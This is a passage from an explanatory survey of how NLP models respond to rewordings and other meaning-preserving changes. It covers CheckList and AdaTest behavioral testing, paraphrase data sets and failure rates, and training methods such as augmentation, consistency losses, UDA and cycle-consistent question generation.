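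The researchers trained a smaller RoBERTa to detect paraphrases in pairs of tweets and tested it on part of the new data. It scored 0.218 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Adding 3,746 of the workers' pairs to the training data raised the score to 0.440, and adding machine-written pairs as well raised it to 0.525. The test set also contains failed attempts, which the entailment model did not accept as paraphrases, so the low first score reflects both missed paraphrases and wrongly accepted pairs.

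No person checked the labels, which makes these results weaker than those from PAWS. The entailment model accepted "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!". It rejected another pair because the new sentence added that Fort Lauderdale is in Florida, a fact it apparently had not learned. RoBERTa's gains after retraining may come partly from learning the mistakes of this larger, related model.

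An entailment model that relied on lexical overlap would also judge that the New York and Florida flight sentences entail each other. This is probably a minor problem here because Bandel and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model trained on MNLI correctly classified about 96% of the overlap cases in HANS, and the payments discouraged workers from reusing words.

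## Invariance tests in behavioral checklists

PAWS and HANS both test for one weakness, a reliance on shared words. A team about to release a model has to worry about many weaknesses and rarely has a labeled data set for each. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList for this purpose, a testing method that comes with software. Invariance tests are one of its three kinds of test. Ribeiro had also led the work on SEARs two years earlier. *Beyond Accuracy* won the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a leading NLP conference.

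### A matrix of capabilities and test types

The tester fills in a table whose rows are language capabilities and whose columns are types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

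- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, like a unit test in software. "The food is not poor." should be positive or neutral.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the prediction the same.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction or to a known label. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

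The last two types are metamorphic tests, so they work on unlabeled text. All three types need only the model's outputs, so a tester can apply them to a commercial service without seeing its code or training data.

A model that always gives the same output passes every invariance test. It also passes the "You are lame." test, because its score never rises, but it fails some minimum functionality tests, because their examples have different correct labels. Ordinary models can also do well on one type of test and poorly on another. Google's sentiment service made no mistakes on the simple sentences about named entities, but it changed 20.8% of its predictions when a place name in a tweet changed.

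### Building one invariance test

The place-name test shows how the method works in practice.

1. The tester picks a cell of the table, here named entities and invariance. The expectation is that a tweet's sentiment does not depend on which place it mentions.
2. The tester collects ordinary text. Ribeiro and colleagues used unlabeled tweets to airlines, such as one from a customer who misses the "#nerdbird" in San Jose.
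3. A function finds the place name and puts another in its place, so "San Jose" becomes "Denver". It skips tweets that mention no place.
4. The model labels both versions and gives a probability for each label.
5. The software compares the two results and counts the failures.

The public code repository for *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes functions for changing names and places, adding typos and expanding contractions. Testers can also write their own in a few lines of code. The names of people and places come from Wikidata, so well-documented people and places are overrepresented.

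A changed label alone does not count as a failure. Let y(x) be the model's label for the original text x, and let p(·) be the probability that the model gives to that label. The altered text x′ fails the test when

y(x′) ≠ y(x) and |p(x′) − p(x)| > 0.1.

If the probability of "neutral" drops from 0.45 to 0.40 and "positive" narrowly overtakes it, the label changes, but the test doesn't count a failure because the model's confidence was low both times. If "neutral" drops from 0.45 to 0.20, the test does count a failure. CheckList's failure rates are therefore somewhat lower than plain flip rates would be. The tweets have no labels, so the rates also include changes from wrong to right. Unlike the flip rates for SEARs, they are calculated only over the inputs that the test changed, so they measure how sensitive a model is to each kind of change.

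### Templates and suggested words

Minimum functionality tests need new sentences, and writing them by hand is slow. CheckList uses templates such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester lists the options for each slot and the software generates every combination, so five negations, six verbs and twenty nouns give 600 sentences. The variety helps because a model may handle "didn't love" but fail on "can't say I love".

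The tester can also leave a blank for RoBERTa to fill. For "I really {mask} the flight.", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists. The suggestions fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, the software's first five suggestions for replacing "good" in "This is a good movie" were "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". For synonym swaps, CheckList can keep only the suggestions that WordNet also lists as synonyms, which removes some of WordNet's wrong-sense synonyms.

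For invariance tests on tweets, RoBERTa generates replacements for neutral words. In one failure, "the nightmare continues" became "our nightmare continues". In another, "concerned that I'm about to fly" became "concerned when I'm about to fly". The second change alters the meaning slightly, so these tests assume only that the correct label stays the same.

### Failure rates

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and found similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews from SST-2. The table gives the percentage of failures on each invariance test for sentiment.

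| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Swap two neighboring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

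The names of the released test files suggest 500 cases per test, which is consistent with most of the rates being multiples of 0.2%. At that size, the margin of error is under 4 points for Google's 20.8% and about 2 points for RoBERTa's 6.4%. The gap between those two is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the gap between RoBERTa and Microsoft's service on place names is too small to distinguish from it.

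BERT and RoBERTa did better than the commercial services on most tests of all three types, although the companies list social media as a use for their products and the two research models were trained on film reviews. Part of the research models' lead on the invariance tests may come from the fact that they rarely predicted "neutral", which left fewer ways for their labels to change. Their training data had only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. That seldom happened, and BERT got 94.6% of simple neutral sentences wrong.

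The researchers ran similar tests on models that detect duplicate questions in Quora Question Pairs. Replacing words with synonyms changed 13.1% of BERT's predictions and 12.7% of RoBERTa's, with replacements as small as "organized" to "organised". Typos changed 18.2% and 12.0%. Replacing a person's name with the same new name in both questions changed 11.8% and 9.4%, even though changing Hillary Clinton to Nicole Perez in both should not affect whether they are duplicates.

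Ribeiro and colleagues also swapped the order of the two questions, which changed 4.4% of BERT's predictions and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. These rates are low, but the evidence is unusually clear. If one question duplicates another, the reverse is true by definition, so nobody has to judge whether the swap kept the meaning.

On SQuAD, typos in the question changed 11.6% of the answers from a large BERT model, and adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage changed 9.8%. One passage says that Newcomen's steam engines "had a duty of about 7 million, but most were closer to 5 million". Misspelling "duty" as "udty" in the question changed the model's answer from 7 million to 5 million.

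### How few of the tests reword a sentence

Most of these invariance tests change a name, a few letters or a single word. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet changes its meaning but not its sentiment, and adding a typo changes only the spelling. Neither kind of test shows how a system responds when someone asks the same question in different words.

The closest test to an invariance test for rewording was directional. The researchers paired a Quora question with a rewording of itself, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?", and expected the answer "duplicate". BERT failed 69.0% of the time and RoBERTa 25.0%. Their accuracy on the standard Quora data was almost the same, 91.1% and 91.3%, and did not reveal this 44-point difference in failure rates.

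These rates are not comparable with the 13% for synonyms, because a model passes the synonym test by giving the same label twice, even a wrong one, but passes the rewording test only by answering "duplicate". The 69.0% is also surprising because, on PAWS, BERT accepted nearly any pair with the same words. The two questions about weight share most of their words, so a detector that only measured overlap would probably accept them. BERT must also have reacted to the added words "Do you think", perhaps because a different opening often marks a different question in the Quora data.

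The minimum functionality tests include one real change of sentence structure, between active and passive. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same, but BERT got 65.8% of such pairs wrong and RoBERTa 98.6%. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" differ in meaning, and the models got 97.4% and 100% of these wrong. A model that only compared the order of the names would fail on both kinds of pair. That can't be RoBERTa's only rule, because it also labeled every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as equivalent. PAWS exposed the same mistake of treating sentences as equivalent when they contain the same words in a different order.

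Template sentences are short and artificial, so failures on them are easy to understand but hard to translate into accuracy on real text. BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, yet both failed simple negation tests. BERT got 84.8% of the test sentences wrong when the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." SST-2's film reviews may contain few sentences of that form, or they may offer other clues to the right label.

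### Did the method help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues first invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis. In the session, it thought of about 30 new tests and had time to implement about 20. Half of the 30 were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about equally between invariance tests and directional expectation tests. The tests covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation such as "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would add CheckList to its development process.

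This shows the method can be useful to people who already test carefully, but there was no comparison group. The researchers also helped write the tests, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research.

In the second study, a controlled comparison, eighteen people with at least intermediate NLP experience spent two hours, including instructions, testing BERT on Quora Question Pairs. Six had no guidance, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six received the descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions. The table gives averages per person.

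| | No guidance | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated their own bugs from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production), where 3 meant a bug worth investigating and fixing. People with the full tool found 6.2 such bugs, nearly three times the 2.2 that people found unaided. Most of that gain came from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of examples by 40 but added only 0.7 bugs, well within the spread of 1.7 that Ribeiro and colleagues report for the group that had only the list.

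Self-rated severity is a weak measure, because people who have just learned a new tool may overrate the bugs they find with it. This is less of a concern here because someone who had written no tests also rated the bugs, and the totals were nearly identical. The small number of participants is still a problem. Participants also wrote only minimum functionality tests, because time was short, so the study doesn't show whether CheckList helps people write good invariance tests.

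### Checking the test cases

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, had people judge test cases generated by three word-substitution attacks and by CheckList's contractions and name changes. They found that 85% of the cases changed the meaning or read unnaturally, and that 44% were false alarms, where the model correctly changed its label but the test recorded an error.

The 44% covers all four techniques together, so it doesn't show how often CheckList's changes cause false alarms. Adding or expanding contractions seems much safer than an attack that turned "frustrating patchwork" into "sparkling patchwork". Changing a name can change the correct answer when the input has two parts. One attack changed "British action wouldn't have mattered" to "Welsh action wouldn't have mattered" and left "British" in the second sentence, so the first no longer contradicted the second. CheckList's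 tests for question pairs avoid this problem by expecting the same prediction when a name changes in both questions and "not duplicate" when it changes in only one. BERT failed the second kind of test 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

Huang and colleagues built an automatic filter called AEON. To avoid the weakness of whole-text similarity scores, it also compares the five-word patches around each change and gives weight to the least similar one. In "Is it OK to leave an iPhone plugged into the charger after 100% charged?", an attack replaced "charged" with "indicted". The two words can be synonyms, but not next to "iPhone" and "charger". A second score estimates how natural the sentence is by hiding each word in turn and measuring the probability a language model assigns to it.

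AEON scored 0.742 at separating cases that kept the meaning from those that did not, and 0.63 at spotting unnatural ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores beat those of earlier measures, but a filter at this level still leaves much for a person to check.

### Other languages and other tasks

CheckList's software can suggest words and supply names in many languages, but a template that works in English often fails in others. Any name can go with any adjective in the English template "{first_name} is {adj}", but in many languages the adjective must agree with the person's gender. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) points out that CheckList cannot enforce agreement between parts of a template.

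*XTREME-R* (2021), a multilingual benchmark, includes CheckList tests professionally translated into 49 languages for $4,360. The English templates and their fill-in words total about 550 words, while the Russian version has 1,043 because it required extra templates. To avoid separate templates for each gender, the benchmark uses only male names in three of its six tests. In some languages, names also take different endings, and the form of a question depends on the adjective.

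K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual CheckList*, automated more of the work. Their procedure fills in an English template, translates the resulting sentences by machine, and groups translations that share a structure into new templates. One English template gave about three Hindi ones. Native speakers corrected or removed about a third of the Hindi templates. This took under two minutes per template, compared with about five minutes to write one from scratch.

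The uncorrected templates gave failure rates similar to those of the corrected ones. On Hindi sentiment, a multilingual model failed 19.3% of the uncorrected tests and 19.7% of the corrected ones. On textual entailment, the rates were 48.4% and 45.1%. K and colleagues then used the procedure for nine more languages and had native speakers check three of them. Across the six capabilities, failure rates before and after correction correlated at 0.97 to 0.99.

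Those high correlations partly reflect the wide range of the French rates, from about 11% to 87%. Over such a range, an error of several points hardly lowers a correlation. For vocabulary in Gujarati, correction reduced the failure rate from 39.1% to 29.1%, removing about a quarter of the apparent failures. K and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail simply because a sentence is ungrammatical. Translation errors can also cause failures. For example, the Hindi version of "the service is poor" used a word that means short of money.

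Researchers have also moved the method to other tasks. *AutoTestForge* (2025) mentions versions for machine translation, hate speech detection and clinical text.

### Tests written by a language model

A low failure rate on a template is weak evidence about sentences that the template cannot produce. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, addressed this with AdaTest, which uses GPT-3 to propose tests. The user starts a topic with a few examples. AdaTest gives seven of them to GPT-3, usually placing those closest to failure last because the last examples influence the output most, and collects 25 to 150 new proposals. It runs these on the model under test and shows the user the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid ones, which then guide the next round.

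The user's check is essential because GPT-3 often gets the expected answer wrong. For example, it proposed that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user rejected the proposal.

In the first study, ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP looked for failures in a commercial sentiment classifier and a text-completion model. They had eight minutes for each combination of model, topic and tool, with the tools in random order. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one of the 80 combinations of user and task, and the difference was one test.

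The sentiment results undercut some of CheckList's reassuring figures. For the same service, CheckList had reported failure rates of 4% on a test that included clearly positive statements and 0% on negated positive ones. Users of AdaTest found many failures in both topics. The service correctly labeled "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. Users also pushed it step by step into a mistake on negation:

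- "This is not good" had a probability of 0 of being positive.
- "I didn't think the pizza was any good" had 0.28.
- "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" had 0.6.
- "I didn't think the eggs were very good" had 0.94.

CheckList's percentages are a model's failure rates on a fixed set of cases. AdaTest searches for failures, so the number it finds is not a failure rate, but its results show that failures exist where a template found none.

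In a second study, 24 people without technical training tried to write harmless political statements that a moderation system would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler interface that showed the prediction at every keystroke. They always used the simpler interface first, for five minutes, and then AdaTest for ten, so practice may explain part of the gain. Half of the participants were progressive and half conservative, and everyone wrote statements for both sides. Other raters accepted their tests twice as often when the statements reflected the participant's own politics, which suggests that a test's validity depends partly on who writes it. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, that lets users answer "Not sure" when they judge an output.

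Ribeiro and Lundberg also used the failures to repair models. They fine-tuned a large RoBERTa sentiment model on tests in which neutral statements about immigration should not be labeled negative. The model then often answered "neutral" for clearly negative statements, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found this fault in a second round of tests and corrected it with further training on both kinds of statement.

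## Training models to give the same answer to rewrites

When a test finds rewordings that change a model's answers, developers can retrain the model on them. Researchers tried this with most of the rewrites described so far. Other researchers developed training methods that compare a model's outputs for different wordings.

### Adding rewrites to the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples to the training set, keeping the original labels. For example, if "The film is a delight" is labeled positive, a developer might add "The movie is a delight" with the same label. This requires no change to the model and no new labeling, but it assumes that the original label is correct for every copy.

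Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the SST and SICK training sets with SCPN, using the templates from their attack, and retrained both classifiers on the originals and paraphrases. They did the same with back-translated paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues applied SEARs to the training data of their image and film-review models. They used only the rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted, four for images and 16 for reviews.

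The table gives percentages. For SCPN and back-translation, a failure occurs when the classifier labels a held-out example correctly but mislabels at least one paraphrase of it. For SEARs, the figure is the model's error rate on inputs it answered correctly before the rules altered them.

| Rewrites | Data | Failures before retraining | Failures after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
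|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST | 41.8 | 31.4 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| SCPN | SICK | 33.8 | 19.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Back-translation | SST | 20.2 | 20.0 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Back-translation | SICK | 20.4 | 11.2 | 82.1 | 82.0 |
| SEARs | Images | 12.6 | 1.4 | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| SEARs | Film reviews | 12.6 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

Failures fell in every row, and accuracy on ordinary data changed little. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the accuracy changes for SEARs are no larger than those from retraining with a different random starting point. Back-translation gave the weakest result. On SST it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and hardly reduced failures, which Iyyer and colleagues say is probably because its paraphrases vary so little in structure.

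The gains look larger than they are, because the rewrites in the test came from the same templates or rules as those in the training data. The SEARs result is the narrowest, since the original image model's training data had no questions beginning with "Which" and the retrained model's had many. The retrained model could handle four known bugs in new questions, which is useful, but the test doesn't show whether training on the spelling "colour" also helps with "grey". Iyyer and colleagues say that their experiment shows robustness only to SCPN's own templates. Such a test can miss a lot, as Jia and Liang had found when their retrained reading model lost nearly all its protection after the distracting sentence was moved to a new position.

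Invalid paraphrases make the SCPN figures harder to interpret. Crowdworkers found that about 23% of the successful SST rewrites no longer had the original label, which accounts for 9.6 points of the 41.8% failure rate before retraining. A good classifier should still be counted as failing on those rewrites, because the label it is scored against is wrong. If the retrained classifier was, its genuine failures fell from 32.2% to about 21.8%, a drop of a third, while the measured rate fell by only a quarter. However, the paraphrased training data probably contained wrong labels too, and a classifier that learned to reproduce them would also have scored better.

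### Paraphrased questions in the training data

Gan and Ng retrained three reading models on SQuAD plus 25,000 automatically paraphrased training questions. They did this twice, once for each of their test sets. For the 1,062 ordinary paraphrases, they generated the extra questions in almost the same way as the test questions, but accepted similarity scores above 0.9 instead of 0.95 to get more variety. Nobody checked these extra questions by hand.

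To match the 56 questions reworded with words from near a wrong answer, the extra questions also had to include such words. A program identified the type of the correct answer, such as a person or a date, and collected sentences from the passage that mentioned something else of that type. It took noun and verb phrases from those sentences, and the paraphraser rewrote the question using them. Gan and Ng lowered the similarity threshold to 0.83 because these phrases could be very different from the words in the question.

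The table gives F1 scores before and after retraining.

| Model | 1,062 paraphrases | All SQuAD development questions | 56 reworded questions | All SQuAD development questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Retrained on ordinary paraphrases* | | *Retrained on questions with traps* | |
| BERT | 87.63 → 88.62 | 91.00 → 90.88 | 63.18 → 73.85 | 91.00 → 90.49 |
| DrQA | 74.25 → 75.00 | 78.38 → 77.86 | 48.94 → 49.86 | 78.38 → 77.45 |
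| BiDAF | 73.51 → 75.94 | 77.46 → 77.10 | 38.30 → 47.49 | 77.46 → 76.19 |

BERT had given a net 40 fewer exact answers on the 1,062 paraphrases than on the original questions, and it regained 11 after retraining. DrQA regained 22, as many as it had lost, and BiDAF regained 25 of 42. On the 56 questions, BERT regained 7 of the 14 exact answers it had lost, BiDAF 5 of 25 and DrQA 1 of 18.

BERT's gain on the 56 questions may be real, but the set is too small to prove it. Gan and Ng report only the totals, not how many answers changed in each direction. If seven questions went from wrong to right and none went the other way, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If 24 improved and 17 got worse, it would occur by chance about a third of the time.

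### Training that doesn't anticipate the test

Shinoda and colleagues object that this kind of retraining requires developers to know in advance which inputs will be difficult for a model. They tried adding variety without targeting a particular test. Their system generates question and answer pairs from SQuAD paragraphs, using random inputs to vary which phrase becomes the answer and how the question is worded. They fine-tuned a smaller BERT on 432,000 of these pairs and then on SQuAD.

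Its score rose from 85.7 to 86.7 on Gan and Ng's 1,062 paraphrases and from 50.2 to 59.0 on the 56 reworded questions. Gan and Ng's targeted training had raised their own BERT's scores by 1.0 and 10.7 points, so the untargeted pairs did almost as well, even though raters judged about 30% of the answers to be wrong and almost a quarter of the questions to make no sense. Shinoda and colleagues credit the variety of the questions. In SQuAD, 58% of the training questions are "what" questions, compared with 10% to 37% in their three generated collections.

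But a model that improves on paraphrases hasn't necessarily become less sensitive to wording. The model in this study also improved on ordinary SQuAD questions, from 83.5 to 84.5, so it may simply have become better at answering questions in general. Gan and Ng's BERT improved on paraphrases while getting slightly worse on ordinary questions, which is better evidence that it became less sensitive to wording.

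Variety also doesn't reliably help. Three other collections of generated questions were each larger than the one with 432,000 pairs, but only one raised the score on the paraphrases, to 86.2. The other two lowered it slightly.

Simpler augmentation does even less for pretrained models. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested back-translation and Easy Data Augmentation, two popular methods that are not specific to any task. Easy Data Augmentation makes small random edits, such as replacing, swapping or deleting words. Across five classification tasks, six data sets and three pretrained models (BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa), neither method consistently improved performance, even when there was little training data. Earlier studies had reported strong gains from the same methods for models without pretraining.

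This result concerns the models' task performance, not how often rewording changed their answers. Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the training data left the SICK classifier's accuracy almost unchanged but greatly reduced its failures under attack. A developer who judged augmentation only by held-out accuracy would see no reason to use it. Still, Longpre and colleagues give good reason to doubt that any rewriting method will help a pretrained model just by adding text.

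### Penalizing different outputs

Augmentation treats an input and its rewrite as two unrelated examples. A consistency loss uses the fact that they belong together, by adding a penalty that grows when the model's outputs for the two differ. For an input x with correct label y and rewrite x′, the usual form is

L = −ln p(y | x) + λ · D(p(· | x), p(· | x′)).

The first term is the task loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. D measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

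A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

Suppose a sentiment model gives a review the probabilities P = (0.9, 0.1) for positive and negative, and gives its rewrite Q = (0.6, 0.4). Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23.

If the two outputs were identical, the result would be 0. The divergence depends on the direction, and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.31 here, so many researchers add or average the two values.

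The model labels both versions positive, so a flip test would record no failure, but the penalty is still above zero. This is useful because training works by small adjustments. The number of flips doesn't change until a probability crosses the boundary between labels, so it can't guide those adjustments, while the KL divergence falls a little each time a step brings the two outputs closer.

The penalty alone is not enough, because a model that gives the same output to every input has a divergence of 0 on every pair. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this. The researchers used only a consistency loss to train a model that answers yes/no questions about medical images, and the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Its outputs for paraphrases became almost identical, but its accuracy fell to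 chance. The researchers then added a task loss to prevent this.

The task loss keeps training from favoring a model that gives the same answer to every question. If half the correct answers are "yes" and a model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, its task loss is about 0.01 on half of the questions and 4.6 on the other half, for an average of 2.3. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for the original question and 0.6 for the rewrite has a task loss of 0.11 and, with λ = 1, a total loss of about 0.33. Training will therefore favor the second model, even though it is less consistent.

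This only works if λ is not too large. A model that always answers (0.5, 0.5) has learned nothing, and its total loss is 0.69 for any λ. The inconsistent model's total loss is 0.11 + 0.23λ, which is higher than 0.69 when λ is above about 2.6.

The same precaution appears in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), which applies a consistency loss to language models that fill in missing words. The rewrites are different sentence patterns for one relation, so "X was born in Y" and "Y is the birthplace of X" would be rewrites of each other. The loss adds up the KL divergence in both directions for every pair of patterns, so five patterns give ten pairs. To preserve the model's other abilities, the researchers compared only the probabilities of candidate answers instead of the whole vocabulary, and they continued the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training.

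### Comparing internal representations

A penalty can also be based on vectors inside the network. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, replaced BERT's input vector for each randomly chosen word with the average vector of a few similar words. The penalty was the squared distance between the vectors that BERT's attention layers produced for the original and altered inputs, measured in a few randomly chosen layers at each training step. They multiplied this penalty by a weight λ and added it to the usual loss for finding the answer.

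The F1 score of the base version of BERT on Gan and Ng's 1,062 paraphrases rose from 85.3 to 86.3, the same one-point gain as from Gan and Ng's paraphrases and from the generated question and answer pairs. But the score on the original questions also rose, from 88.0 to 88.9, so the gap between original and reworded questions hardly changed (2.7 points before and 2.6 after). When Xu and colleagues altered only the words of the question, not the passage, the score on the originals stayed at 88.0 and the score on paraphrases rose to 86.2, which shrank the gap to 1.8 points.

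The results on the 56 reworded questions are erratic, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the set's small size. Altering only the question raised the score from 56.6 to 65.5, while altering both question and passage raised it to 60.8. For the large version of BERT, altering only the question lowered the score from 79.6 to 78.0.

### Consistency training on unlabeled text

Since D compares two outputs of the same model, it doesn't require a correct label, so developers can calculate it on ordinary unlabeled text. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used this to train classifiers with very few labeled examples. At each step, their method (UDA) does the following:

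1. It calculates the ordinary task loss on a small batch of labeled texts.
2. It takes a larger batch of unlabeled texts and rewrites each one, usually by back-translation through French.
3. It calculates the model's output for each original and treats that output as a fixed target.
4. It penalizes the model when its output for the rewrite differs from the target.
5. It adds the two losses, usually with λ = 1, and adjusts the model.

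Because the target is fixed, each adjustment moves the output for the rewrite toward the output for the original, not the reverse. The penalty in the fourth step is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so training works the same way with either.

On IMDb film reviews, UDA reached an error rate of 4.20% with 20 labeled examples, lower than the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000. Xie and colleagues found that varied paraphrases matter, so they sampled translations at random instead of always taking the most probable ones. In topic classification, a few keywords often decide the label and back-translation might change them, so they replaced only uninformative words.

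Xie and colleagues explain the gain by picturing every text as a point, with a line between two points if one text can be a rewrite of the other. If rewriting never changes the label, all the texts in a connected group have the same label. One labeled example is then enough to label the whole group, because the consistency loss spreads its label along the lines. Ordinary augmentation spreads the label only to direct rewrites of labeled texts.

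If a share P_i of all texts belongs to group i, the probability that m random labeled examples leave a new text's group without any label is

Σ_i P_i · (1 − P_i)^m.

With 20 labeled examples and 100 groups of equal size, the probability that a new text's group contains no labeled example is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the rewrites are varied enough to connect all positive reviews with one another and all negative reviews with one another, there are only two groups, and the probability falls to 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

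The explanation depends on rewrites never changing the label, but real ones sometimes do. A rewrite that turns a riveting film into a baffling one would connect the positive group to the negative one, and labels could then spread in the wrong direction. A few such mistakes are probably harmless, as the IMDb result suggests, but the theory doesn't establish how many are too many. Xie and colleagues recommend back-translation partly because it tends to preserve meaning.

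Longpre and colleagues also used back-translation but found no consistent gain for pretrained models. The results probably differ because Longpre and colleagues augmented labeled examples, while UDA's consistency loss adds a large amount of text that the classifier would otherwise never see. Xie and colleagues describe ordinary augmentation as a "cherry on the cake", a steady but limited improvement. Neither study measured how often rewording changed a model's answer.

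### Generating questions during training

Shah and colleagues trained a visual question-answering model together with a second model that writes questions. Their method, cycle-consistent training, starts from an image I, a question Q and its correct answer A.

1. The answering model reads Q and the image and predicts an answer, A′.
2. The question-writing model takes A′ and the image and writes a new question, Q′. It learns to reconstruct Q.
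3. The answering model reads Q′ and the image and predicts an answer, A″.

The total loss has three terms:

L = L_F(A, A′) + λ_G · L_G(Q, Q′) + λ_C · L_cycle(A, A″).

L_F penalizes a wrong answer to the original question, L_G penalizes a generated question that differs from the original, and L_cycle penalizes a wrong answer to the generated question. Shah and colleagues weight L_G by λ_G = 1 and L_cycle by λ_C = 0.5. L_cycle compares A″, the model's answer to the generated question, with the correct answer rather than with A′, its answer to the original, so giving the same answer every time does not in itself lower the loss. They describe the method as data augmentation that generates rewrites during training.

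An answer such as "yes" fits countless questions, so the question writer needs more information to reproduce the original. It receives the answering model's probabilities for all the answers, not just the top one, along with the parts of the image that the answering model relied on. Giving it the whole image instead reduced the gain in CS(4), the share of question groups in which the model gets all four wordings right, from 8.08 to 3.58 points. (Shah and colleagues attribute this comparison to Pythia, but 8.08 points is the gain that their results show for BUTD.)

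Two further measures keep bad questions from spoiling the training. A filter passes a generated question to the third step only if the model answers it correctly or if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original question's is above 0.9. The researchers also switched on L_cycle only after 5,500 training steps, because the two models could otherwise have learned to satisfy it with useless questions and answers.

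The table compares three models before and after cycle-consistent training. The last two columns give accuracy on the standard VQA v2.0 validation set, first with L_cycle but no filter, then with the complete method.

| Model | CS(4) | Accuracy on rewordings | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, no filter | Standard accuracy, complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.47 → 42.55 | 51.22 → 52.58 | 65.05 | 60.84 | 65.53 |
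| Pythia | 39.49 → 44.30 | 54.20 → 55.65 | 65.78 | 62.08 | 66.03 |
| BAN | 39.87 → 48.18 | 55.87 → 56.59 | 66.04 | 64.96 | 66.77 |

Without the filter, standard accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points, because many generated questions were not valid rewordings and the model learned from questions paired with wrong answers. With the filter, accuracy rose slightly above its starting point.

CS(4) rose by 5 to 8 points, but accuracy on the rewordings rose by only about 1 point. A model can raise CS(4) without giving more correct answers overall by getting all four wordings right for some questions and all four wrong for others, which would be the intended effect of the training. The exact size of the gain in CS(4) is less certain, because the consensus scores that Shah and colleagues report for the models before retraining do not fully agree with one another.

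This test is fairer than the ones for SCPN and SEARs. People wrote the rewordings in the VQA-Rephrasings test set, and the models never trained on them, so the gain can't come from learning the patterns of one generator.

### Pulling rewordings together and pushing other questions apart

Contrastive training draws rewordings closer together, as a consistency loss does, but also pushes apart questions that have different answers. Kant and colleagues call their version ConClaT, for "Contrast and Classify Training".

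They used back-translation through 88 pairs of translation systems to write an average of 27 paraphrases of each training question. The average similarity to the original was 0.88. They kept only paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.95 and chose three at random. This strict limit helps ensure that the paraphrases are valid, but it also removes the most varied ones.

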